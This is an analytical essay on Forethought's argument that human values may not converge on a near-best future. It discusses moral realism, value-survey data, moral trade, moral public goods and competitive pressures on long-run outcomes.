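A woman who restores wetlands may believe that this is the best thing she could do with her life. If she would carry on even after learning that other work did more good, she cares about wetlands in particular, which philosophers call promoting the good *de re*. If she would change course, she is promoting the good *de dicto*, because she aims at whatever is in fact best. She therefore has a reason to find out what that is. A world full of people devoted to particular good causes could still fail to achieve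 what is best if none of them had identified it.

A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay told Forethought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. They thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and bring it about. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is very implausible. A dictator could learn what is good and not care. Even if moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, a dictator who likes his present goals could refuse to learn what is good.

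The dictator is a useful test because nobody can argue with him, outvote him or replace him. If he would still reach the best future, thinking itself must lead there. Otherwise, convergence has to come from people correcting one another, which depends on what sort of society they have.

### One destination for everyone

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, holds an unusually confident version of the convergence view. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he argues that a small group may have to act to stop AI from destroying the world, and that this group must not then impose its own morals on everyone else. He says we would think it a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morality permanently, and our descendants would feel the same about ours. He thinks the group should hand the future over to a process that lets moral views grow. It shouldn't matter who does this, in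 his view, as long as they do it correctly, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well" that people reach from different starting points.

Soares makes the claim more precise in a footnote about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He guesses that following his own extrapolated wishes would give the same or nearly the same result as following all of humanity's. One reason he gives is that his extrapolated self might choose to follow everybody's wishes. This reason applies to people who, after reflection, want others to have a say, but not to someone who still wants one religion everywhere after reflection.

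Soares's other reasons for optimism are mostly about competence. He argues that scientists have a good record on problems that looked hard, and that people would have plenty of time once nobody could destroy the world at short notice. He also thinks that getting through the dangerous period would take unusual sanity, and he expects people that sane to see why they shouldn't lock in their current opinions. That is a reasonable guess about the people he has in mind, but it assumes they will be the ones who win, and a less scrupulous group might be competent enough to win too.

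Soares is much more pessimistic about a humanity that never builds superintelligent AI. He very roughly estimates a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower it and a 30% chance that AI the aliens had lost control of would do so. These estimates mostly reflect a fear that humans would be too weak to keep control, so they have little bearing on whether human values would converge. But he also thinks that people without superintelligent AI would use the future far less well than people who had its help.

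One commenter on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* answers that there is no single set of values that societies would converge on. Values that agree so far can be extended in many ways, and none of them is neutral, because any method of extrapolating people's values favours some values over others. The commenter isn't very worried by this, because many of the methods would give results that are different but about as good as one another. On this view, societies could end up with different values and still produce futures of similar worth.

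A second commenter defends Soares by pointing out that human brains are very similar, and that people have come to agree on a great deal even though they now live in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. The commenter expects people who reflect to agree on whether slavery is wrong but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and thinks disagreements like the one about ice cream are harmless because people can choose for themselves. The commenter also thinks a utilitarian and someone raised as a Catholic would agree more after reflection than their doctrines suggest, because reflection would remove the Catholic's false beliefs.

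Letting people choose works well if each choice mainly affects the chooser, or if value has a low limit that most free societies come close to. It works less well if value rises in proportion to the resources used, because groups that disagree slightly about which kind of bliss is best might then regard each other's galaxies as nearly wasted. Whether a disagreement is a moral one, like that over slavery, or a matter of taste, like that over ice cream, depends partly on how much is at stake, and people may not be able to tell in advance which kind it is.

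### What people agree about now

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. This might suggest that humans already share most of their values and have only details left to settle.

Forethought replies that health and wealth are useful for nearly any purpose, so people's agreement about them is weak evidence of what they ultimately want. Hedonists and preference-satisfactionists will both pay to cure malaria, but they would disagree about what to pursue once nobody was ill or poor. The hedonists' preferred life might slowly turn into a bliss so uniform that it contains hardly any preferences. From some point on, each change that hedonists considered an improvement would be a loss to preference-satisfactionists.

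Pressure also makes people's values look more alike than they otherwise would. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, said he had received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Britain pushed other countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. As the Mormon case shows, beliefs can follow behaviour, so agreement that began under pressure may become sincere. But the agreement reflects who had the power to apply pressure, and it may not last among societies that no longer need to trade with or fear one another.

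People have done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, whichever way they are heading. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison is a good reason not to read too much into present agreement, but it assumes that the walkers have no common destination. If reflection leads people towards the same values, more of it will bring them together. The lack of reflection so far is therefore only weak evidence that people's values will diverge, and it mostly leaves us not knowing whether they will.

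Even extensive agreement may not be enough if few possible futures are near-best. Two groups could rank the improvements they want and find that the first thousand items match. After making those improvements, they might find that pursuing a near-best future by one group's standards rules out reaching one by the other's.

### Has moral progress brought people together?

Slavery is now illegal, women can vote in most of the world, and governments that don't hold real elections usually pretend to, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago. In the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981, industrialisation is associated with a shift from religious and traditional values towards secular ones, and later growth with more interest in self-expression. If these changes happen because people are growing wiser, we might expect them to continue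 until everyone agrees.

Forethought doubts that human societies would come to share the same values. Modern people judge progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to them to have moved in the right direction. Several explanations for the spread of liberal values also give no reason to expect it to continue. These values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the major wars. They may have spread because they help an industrial economy to grow, an advantage they could lose once machines do all the work. Or countries may have conformed to them in order to trade and keep the peace.

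The record also looks less impressive according to some moral views. On the total view, small families are an enormous loss. If the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would have over a billion people today, most of them presumably glad to be alive. A utilitarian could add the spread of factory farms, the rise in imprisonment, and decades of excessive caution about nuclear power and new medicines. Forethought admits that every item on this list is disputable, but part of the difficulty is that the people who would dispute them also have modern values.

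Much past progress came from groups that spoke up for themselves, as when workers went on strike and women campaigned for the vote. Even if speaking up was entirely reliable for those groups, it may be useless for the questions that remain, such as how many people there should be.

The claim that values have been converging is doubtful. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. It measured how widely countries' average answers were spread on 40 questions asked in all seven rounds of the survey. The spread grew over time on 27 of the 40. It grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience: by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn to obey.

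Countries in the same part of the world have become more alike in their values, while rich Western countries have moved away from everyone else. When the survey first covered Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Some of this divergence could be temporary. If values change in the same way in every country but start changing later in some, countries will first diverge and then converge as the later ones catch up. The figures for Canada and Hong Kong, which had similar incomes in both 2000 and 2020, are consistent with this. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap widened by half, but Hong Kong ended up close to where Canada had been twenty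 years earlier. The divergence also slowed in later rounds of the survey. But a delay can't explain why Pakistan moved in the opposite direction from Australia on obedience.

We can learn very little about the long run from these answers. The survey recorded what people thought on the day, without first giving them a long period to consider the arguments on both sides. The questions are also mostly about conduct in ordinary life, and we can't infer from a person's opinion of divorce whether, after long thought, they would fill a galaxy with a few long lives or many short ones. Jackson and Medvedev do show that forty years of growing wealth and contact were not enough to make national values converge, which is some evidence against the view that prosperity alone will produce convergence.

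Philosophers have spent longer than most people studying and debating moral questions, but they haven't converged on even the outline of a moral theory, despite having similar training and reading the same books. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from 1,785 philosophers. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism. Among the main theories of right action, 32% favoured deontology (which puts duties and rights first), 31% favoured consequentialism, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, though respondents could choose more than one.

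But each philosopher has had only one career to work on these questions, and a profession that rewards original arguments may encourage disagreement. Philosophers may also not be clever enough. Forethought quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* suggesting that our most celebrated philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If so, their disagreement is evidence that the questions are hard, but much weaker evidence about what better thinkers would conclude.

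### Would better advice settle it?

Future people may have far better advisers than any philosopher Bourget and Chalmers could have surveyed. Forethought expects AI systems eventually to reason about ethics better than any human can. A person might use them to simulate billions of versions of her own reflection, each with a different starting point and lasting the equivalent of millions of years. Much disagreement rests on factual mistakes, or on errors of reasoning that people would recognise once someone pointed them out. Good advisers could resolve nearly all such disagreement.

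This is probably the best reason to expect more agreement than we have now. How much disagreement would remain is still unclear, because people with no false beliefs can still start with different values and trust different ways of thinking.

People also have to want the advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out a programme, but rarely whether the programme is fundamentally misguided. Forethought expects many people to use AI in the same way. An environmentalist or a religious believer could ask AI to reflect endlessly on how best to serve their cause without ever asking it to question the cause itself.

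Some people wouldn't follow advice about what they would value after long reflection, even if they had asked for it. Suppose someone wants to buy their partner a birthday present, but strongly suspects that after aeons of ethical reflection they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Most people would regard a future self who wanted them to give the money to the stranger as an alien, not as an authority. The adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of study may not persuade them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

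The priest may be the wrong comparison for a whole civilisation. No one could have persuaded him to care about online privacy, but his remote descendants do because they grew up with computers. Moral views could change in the same way, with each generation going a little further than its parents. That would take time, and earlier generations would have to leave some questions open for later ones.

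### What the very rich would want

Another argument for optimism requires hardly any moral improvement. Most people care mainly about themselves and a little about doing good. Their own wants are fairly easy to satisfy, but there is always more good they could do with more money. So if people become rich enough, they will spend nearly all their money on doing good.

*Beyond Existential Risk* writes this as a utility function,

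*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is what a person spends on self-interested goods and *y* is what she spends on moral ones. The function *f* is strictly concave, which means that each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less than the one before. The function *g* is at least approximately a straight line, so the thousandth moral dollar is worth about as much to her as the first. Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*.

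For example, let *f*(*x*) = ln *x* and *g*(*y*) = *y*/1,000,000, with spending in dollars a year. An extra dollar spent on herself adds 1/*x*, and an extra dollar spent on moral goods always adds a millionth, so she spends her first million dollars on herself and everything beyond that on doing good. With an income of half a million she gives nothing, with ten million she gives 90%, and with a billion she gives 99.9%. If she cared only half as much about doing good, she would keep two million for herself and still give 99.8% of a billion. Once people are rich enough, the strength of their altruism hardly affects the share they give, as long as they have some.

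But suppose she also wants monuments to herself and never tires of them, so each extra dollar spent on them adds the same small amount *c*. If *c* is slightly more than a millionth, monuments take every dollar beyond roughly the first million, and doing good gets nothing. If *c* is slightly less, doing good takes those dollars and monuments get nothing. So the argument shows only that the very rich will spend nearly everything on whichever want is slowest to satisfy, and Forethought points out that this need not be a moral one. Some people might want two thousand years of bliss twice as much as one thousand, or prefer two thousand blissful copies of themselves to one thousand, and others might collect galaxies as a hobby.

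Some desires are hard to satisfy only when many people share them. If only one person wants to be richer than everyone else, she will stop caring about money once she is. But if a thousand people each want to be the richest, none of them can stop accumulating wealth without risking being overtaken, so together they can use any amount of it.

The all-or-nothing result depends on satisfaction rising in exact proportion to spending. If returns diminish even slightly, someone who cares about both moral goods and monuments will split her money between them. For example, if the satisfaction from each rises with spending to the power 0.9, someone who cares 10% more about monuments will put about 72% of her spare money into them and 28% into doing good. If typical people were like that, more than a quarter of all resources would go to moral ends. On a linear view of value, that would be much better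 than nothing if the money went to the right moral ends, but it might instead go to building temples to a favoured god.

By Forethought's estimate, billionaires now give away roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn each year at a real return of 5%. They own around $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at that rate, and they give away about $50 billion. Forethought adds that, across the population, wealth correlates very little with the share of it that people give away, and that within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

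Forethought rightly calls this weak evidence. A billionaire with average habits and $5 billion would have an income of $250 million and give away about $16 million, or 6%. He probably reinvests most of the other $234 million rather than spending it on himself, and he or his heirs may give it away later, or never. The 6% is a share of income, whereas the argument from wealth is about what people eventually do with their money. Still, someone who was already satisfied and had even a mild wish to do good would have little reason to wait, unless he expected to do more good later. The fact that so many wait suggests that they also want something else, such as control of a company or a place in the rankings, and more wealth may not satisfy those wants.

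### If there are moral facts

Forethought's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, there is a correct view for people to find, but they may not want to act on it. If realism is false, people will be happy to act on their values, but there is little reason to expect those values to match.

If moral realism is true, moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, and there is no particular reason to expect them to suit us. Forethought expects the correct moral view to strike most people as very weird, even alien. *Externalists* think someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If they are right, a whole society could learn the truth and carry on as before, much as many of us believe we ought to give more to charity and don't. *Internalists* think a moral belief always motivates to some degree. If they are right, people who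 like their present goals have a reason to avoid learning the truth. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that such people might bind themselves in advance to use their resources for the original purpose, or arrange never to hear the arguments that would change their minds.

Avoiding a truth is easier for a dictator than for a civilisation. In a free society, some people would be curious and would tell others what they learned, and children would grow up hearing the correct view from someone. Avoiding a truth for a million years would take either extraordinary discipline or a lot of censorship.

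The argument from wealth also helps the realist, at least against externalism. If everyone knew what was good but cared about it only faintly, people with enormous resources might still devote a large share of them to it. The two arguments are complementary, since realism would give altruists the same goal and wealth would let a weak motive have a large effect. That motive would still have to compete with every other want that is slow to satisfy, and it might well lose if the right view is as alien as Forethought supposes.

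Under one version of moral realism, people might not need moral motives to create a good future. Suppose that goodness is a property of certain conscious experiences, that we are directly acquainted with it when we have them, and that this acquaintance tends to make us believe the experiences are good. If the value of a future is also just the sum of everyone's wellbeing, people who pursue their own interests will be drawn to the same kinds of experience and will produce much of what matters without intending to.

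Forethought thinks this has some merit but isn't confident. The best experiences might be ones no human can have while remaining human, just as a bat can't know what it is like to be a person and still be a bat. If so, nobody would seek them out of self-interest. Self-interest also gives people little reason to create happy strangers, and can give them a reason to create unhappy servants.

### If there are none

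Suppose instead that nothing is good independently of what people value. On the simplest version of this view, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. Everyone prefers that they themselves not starve, so people's preferences already conflict, and society can't converge on all of them. On a more sophisticated version, one outcome is better for you if you would prefer it after some ideal process of reflection. Forethought asks who decides what counts as ideal. A single correct process would be the kind of objective standard that led people to reject realism. If each person's process is up to them, they must decide how much to trust first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, what to do about contradictions, and how far from their present views they are willing to go.

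Forethought calls such choices *free parameters*, by analogy with the numbers in a scientific model that the theory doesn't fix. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians would still have to agree on many of them, such as what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, including experiences that nobody has ever had. Forethought thinks shared human nature can't settle these questions, because there are so many possible answers that two people would be very unlikely to choose the same ones.

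How closely people's values must converge depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution of value is. A small disagreement loses little value if the tail is light and a great deal if it is very heavy. The free parameters therefore prevent sufficient convergence only if the best uses of resources are far better than the merely excellent ones, and there is little evidence that they are. Someone who doubts this can accept everything Forethought claims about free parameters and still expect reflective people to find one another's futures quite good.

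Many people think humans would converge on the same values while aliens and AI systems would end up with different ones. Forethought finds this less plausible than either broad convergence, which would include aliens and AI systems, or hardly any convergence, even among humans. Everyone would reach the same very specific values only if something about the world guided them there, such as stronger arguments for the correct view, and this would presumably guide other thoughtful beings as well. Without such guidance, being human would not be enough to make people converge.

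Soares's footnote suggests a possible way out for the intermediate view. People's reflective values may be partly about how decisions are made, and not only about which experiences fill the galaxies. Someone who wants everybody to have a fair share and live as they choose would count a great many futures as near-best. Two such people could disagree about every free parameter of pleasure without ruining each other's futures. Shared human psychology might be enough for people to agree on this ideal, since most already have some sense of fairness. But they would also have to agree on who "everybody" includes. Societies could sincerely follow the same ideal while one gives a share to every digital mind, another gives shares only to biological humans, and a third sets something aside for people who don't exist yet.

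## Would trade and divided control reduce the differences?

People who never come to agree about what is good may still get most of what they want, as long as they want different things. One way is through *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different moral views that each thinks makes the world better. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about farmed animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat.

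Forethought applies the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people hold common-sense moral views, according to which a common-sense utopia would have most of the value anyone could want, and a minority are total utilitarians. Both groups could get nearly everything they want if the majority turned the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and the minority used every other reachable galaxy to create as much wellbeing as possible.

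Suppose the utilitarians begin with 1% of everything. Without a trade, their future is worth 0.01 by their linear standard. With the trade, they get all but one of 20 billion galaxies, and their future is worth almost exactly 1. The majority keeps the Milky Way and gives up its 99% share of the other galaxies. If the majority thinks one solar system already provides 0.8 of all possible value, then the Milky Way alone provides all but a trillionth at most. The utilitarians would have to offer something in return for that loss, such as help for people alive now, but it wouldn't need to be much.

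If people could always make trades like this, human-directed futures would be much more alike, because it would hardly matter which group started with more. Forethought considers such trade the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he guesses 5–10%, partly because of trade.

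### What a trade needs

For trade to help, someone must want what is in fact good and have something to trade. Forethought's hopes depend on a minority who hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, which could be as small as one person in a million. If ten billion people shared power equally, that minority would have ten thousand members, but if a thousand people picked at random held all the power, the chance that even one of them belonged to it would be only about 0.1%.

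The parties also have to trust each other. Ord distinguishes two problems, both worse in moral trade than in ordinary trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul is still avoiding meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Receipts, deposits and penalties help with the first problem, but contract law can't establish what Paul would otherwise have done. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break and to find good deals with very little effort. That would solve most of the first problem, but it is less clear that it would solve the second, since a group that had never wanted some distant galaxies could pretend it had planned to settle them and demand payment for staying away.

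Finally, the parties have to value different things. Some groups might want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some might care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, or want resources soon when others are willing to wait. They could also differ in their attitudes to risk, which would matter because even an advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

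Even directly opposed parties can have something to trade. In another of Ord's examples, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Their gifts would cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which both prefer.

Institutions could prevent good trades. A majority might ban an activity that it doesn't care for but that a minority considers the best use of its resources. The timing of a bargain can also matter. People who bargain before they are rich may settle for comforts that take few resources to provide, but once they are rich they may compete for every galaxy.

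### Groups that want the same galaxies

When two groups both hold linear views, each wants the last galaxy as much as the first. Neither will give up distant resources for little in return, so they can't make the utilitarians' bargain. They can still gain by finding a use of resources that is good on both views. For example, hedonists who want bliss and others who want wisdom might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If each group owns half of everything and they devote it all to this society, which achieves 90% of the best possible value on each view, both go from 50% to 90%.

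That gain is limited, because a group that starts with half the resources can never do more than double its value. A hundred equal groups could in principle each gain a hundredfold, but only if some use of the resources were nearly ideal on all hundred views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) says that such a use probably wouldn't usually exist. Each group would accept any compromise worth more than 0.01 of its ideal, but if the best uses are thousands of times better than everything else, even a compromise that good may not exist.

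Groups with similar values may have less to gain from trading with each other than groups with very different values. If two peoples each want to fill space with worship of their own god, the same temple can't serve both gods. Either people might find it easier to make a deal with environmentalists.

A lottery doesn't help much either. Ord suggests that two people who achieve more together than apart could toss a coin to decide whose project they both join. But on a linear view, the toss gains nothing unless one large project is more efficient than two small ones, because half the galaxies for certain are worth the same as an even chance of all of them.

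The starting shares therefore matter a great deal on linear views. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in *N* has the right altruistic values, such people will make up about ten in *N* of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. They would be overrepresented because few people now care about resources on a cosmic scale, and those who do tend to be altruists. But wealth and reflection might give many other people linear preferences too. If one person in a thousand has the right values, wealth is equal, and everyone with easily satisfied wants trades away the distant galaxies, about 1% of those galaxies would go to the best use.

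### The value of a share

Suppose a share *s* of all resources goes to the best use, and the rest goes to uses that give a fraction *e* as much value per unit. On a linear view, the future is worth

*V* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*,

where 1 is the value of putting everything to the best use. Let *e* be 0.001, so that other uses are a thousandth as good as the best. The future is then worth 0.011 if *s* is 0.01, 0.101 if *s* is 0.1, and 0.5005 if *s* is 0.5. Almost all the value comes from the share that goes to the best use, and it rises steadily with that share.

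This is the basis of an argument in *Beyond Existential Risk* against Dichotomy and its two clusters of futures. Even if the best use is vastly better than the others, a future could have anything from almost none to all of the possible value, depending on how much of space goes to people who choose the best use. Individuals may split their own budgets as well. People could also move the future out of the two clusters by changing the shares, for instance by giving better moral views slightly more representation when settlers divide up space. (The change would have to last, of course.)

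This formula allows intermediate values, but their likelihood depends on how control is divided. Suppose anyone who controls a territory has a 10% chance of choosing the best use, and *e* is again 0.001. If one ruler controls everything, the future is worth 1 with a probability of 10% and 0.001 otherwise, so its possible values fall into two clusters, as Dichotomy says. If a hundred rulers with equal territories choose independently, the value is between about 0.05 and 0.15 more than nine times in ten. The expected value is 0.10 in both cases, so divided control makes futures more alike but no better on average. It also almost rules out a future in which everything goes to the best use. If the hundred rulers read the same books and consult the same advisers, they will tend to make the same choice, and the possible values will again form two clusters.

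Divided control can also lower the top of the scale. If we knew that a hundred independent rulers would share space, about 23 of them would choose the best use in a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile. A future in which ten of them chose it would then be worth about 0.44, even though the future itself would be no better than before.

The formula applies only to linear views. On a view with a low upper limit on value, the size of the share hardly matters, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this is true only if the other groups don't produce bads.

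### Evils and threats

Other groups may do things that are worse than leaving their territory empty, such as spreading wildlife that suffers, which would make *e* negative. If *e* is −0.1, a linear view implies that the future is worse than extinction unless more than an eleventh of all resources go to the best use.

Trade can sometimes prevent such evils. Forethought gives the example of a majority who care little about digital minds. If the majority would give up little by treating those minds well, a minority who care a great deal could pay them to do it. But an offer of payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord mentions a man who thinks animals don't matter and takes up eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect this to make things worse overall, because people who thought their offers were doing harm would stop making them.

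That reply is less reassuring if the other side can commit itself to carrying out threats. The technology that makes contracts unbreakable could also make threats more believable. For example, a group might bind itself to mistreat a great many animals unless people who care about animals hand over some of their resources. Those people would then either lose resources to uses they consider worthless or see the animals suffer. Either way, they would probably think the world worse than if the group had never existed.

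Forethought admits it hasn't studied threats closely and notes that little has been published about them, partly because researchers worry that writing about threats will encourage them. It adds that people with the right moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It also isn't obvious that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

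Forethought's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future depend on the moral view and on whether people carry out threats:

| Moral view | No threats carried out | A small but meaningful share of resources spent carrying out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bads subtracted from goods first, bads weighted heavily | Likely | Unlikely |
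| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Likely | Unlikely, with a value of zero at most |
| No upper limit, bads not weighted heavily | Unlikely, unless other groups' favoured uses suit this view | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| No upper limit, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The "likely" in the third row seems too hopeful, because on such views misery from neglect is as bad as misery from threats. People would have to prevent threats and also buy out nearly every practice that causes suffering.

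On linear views, the damage from threats depends on how much good there is to lose. Suppose 1% of resources goes into carrying out threats and the other 99% goes to the best use. On a scale where putting all resources to the best use is worth 1, the future is worth 0.98 if bads count as much as goods, 0.89 if they count ten times as much, and slightly less than zero if they count a hundred times as much. So when nearly all other resources are used well, a small share spent on threats is ruinous only if bads count far more than goods. But if only 1% of resources goes to the best use, spending another 1% on threats cancels nearly all of the value, even with equal weights.

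### Goods that everyone wants a little

Trade between two linear views produces little gain, but an agreement among many people can produce a great deal if they all care slightly about the same thing. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he keeps it. If all thousand nobles agree to give a dollar each, the peasants get a thousand dollars for each dollar a noble gives, and the deal is worth ten times what it costs him by his own standards.

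Relief for the peasants is a *moral public good*, something many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might be willing to help the poor if everyone else did too.

The same reasoning applies to galaxies. Forethought imagines a million people who each own one. Each can fill it with simulations of himself or with "consensium", meaning whatever good everyone values. He values a galaxy of his own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and other people's simulations not at all. If they act separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switch to consensium, each gives up one galaxy of simulations, worth 1,000 galaxies of consensium to him, and gets a million galaxies of consensium.

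Forethought's main model has ten billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10^-12)*g*,

where *x* is spending on his own basic wants, *y* is spending on simulations of himself, and *g* is everybody's total spending on consensium. The results depend on who holds the money and whether people can coordinate:

| Who decides | Basic wants | Simulations | Consensium |
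|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

To a person acting alone, another dollar of simulations is worth 0.025 and another dollar of consensium is worth almost nothing. When ten billion people match one another's spending, his dollar brings ten billion dollars of consensium, worth 0.05 to him, so he stops paying for simulations. With these numbers, at least five billion people must take part for consensium to be worth buying. The same people with the same wants therefore spend either nothing or 99% of their wealth on consensium, depending on their institutions. In this model, coordination makes people's degree of altruism matter less, but it greatly increases the difference between futures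 with good institutions and futures without them.

Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be widely spread, under a government that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for, though it says other considerations also affect how power should be distributed. It warns against a world of millions of independent states, because each person would want to keep their own simulations and let others pay for consensium.

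Voluntary agreements may not overcome this problem. Suppose a thousand people value consensium 1% as much as their own simulations, and a contract takes effect if 90% of them sign. Each signer would get nine times the value of what they contributed, but Forethought calculates only about a 33% chance that enough people would sign. Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation to leave it to others, but one stubborn person could then block the deal. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium, so that they wouldn't be asked to contribute.

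The case for spreading power also depends on people's preferences. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever those goods cost, as many donors now seem to, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes any difference. With some other preferences, a dictator does better. Suppose each person first wants one unit for himself, and values a unit of consensium 0.0005 times as much. A dictator with 2,000 units keeps one and spends 1,999 on consensium. A thousand people with two units each spend only 1,000 on it, even if they coordinate, because each keeps one unit for himself.

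Forethought suggests that even a selfish dictator might devote resources to consensium if he accepted *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. On this idea, his choice is evidence about what similar decision-makers elsewhere in the universe will choose, including ones he can never contact. If he produces consensium, he should expect many of them to do the same, and he values theirs as well as his own. This would remove the temptation to leave it to others, but the argument requires a disputed theory of rational choice and enough similarity between distant minds.

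People might also coordinate on the wrong things, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively or leaving vast regions of space empty as nature reserves. They may also prefer a narrower good to one that everyone shares. Suppose that, in a population of ten billion, one person in ten belongs to a certain nation, and its members value national benefit a hundred times as much as consensium. A deal among those billion members is worth ten times as much to each of them as a deal among all ten billion people, so they would spend their galaxies on the nation.

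## Would early differences last?

How much institutions and shares of power affect the value of the whole future depends on how long their effects last. Suppose two civilisations both survive for a billion years, and one gives digital minds legal rights in 2100 while the other waits until 2300. If they are otherwise alike, they differ for 200 years, or 0.00002% of their history. Many people suspect that nearly everything we could change about the future, apart from whether we go extinct, would make a similarly brief difference.

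Futures that start differently could end alike in two ways, even if reflection never leads people to agree. Competition could favour the same traits everywhere, whoever was in charge at the start, or later events could gradually cancel the effects of those early differences.

### Competition

Farming spread across the world even though few people would have chosen it. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

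Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied. People might still make all the decisions in an evolutionary future without anyone choosing its overall direction, so it could be human-directed in a thin sense.

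The main examples come from Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and from the economist Robin Hanson. If employers can copy and edit digital minds, the minds that work best will multiply, whether they work out of joy or fear. In Bostrom's most extreme case, the minds stop being conscious altogether because consciousness doesn't help them compete. In Hanson's example, space settlers who do nothing but reproduce and claim territory might gradually displace everyone else.

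A group with even a tiny growth advantage can become the majority if the advantage lasts. Suppose one settler in a million cares only about expansion, and the ratio of these settlers to everyone else grows by 0.1% a century. They will be half the population after about 1.4 million years, and 99.9% after about 2.1 million. If they had started as one in a thousand, they would have reached half only 700,000 years sooner, so even a thousandfold difference at the start would hardly matter in a future lasting billions of years.

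But this assumes that other goals slow people down. Patient people could expand first and pursue their other goals once there was nothing left to claim. Competition would then favour patience and skill, and people's ultimate goals could remain as varied as before.

People today also keep many practices that don't help them compete. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and constitutions and religions survive for centuries without obviously being the most advantageous ones. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, incomes must eventually stop rising, and population growth could push them back down. Technology also changes too quickly now for the practices best suited to any one stage to take over, but they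 would have time to do so if technology stopped improving.

The argument about incomes depends on nobody limiting population growth. But even if people did eventually gain control, competition might already have given them values that almost no one before them would have chosen, and they would choose their future based on those values.

### Effects that fade

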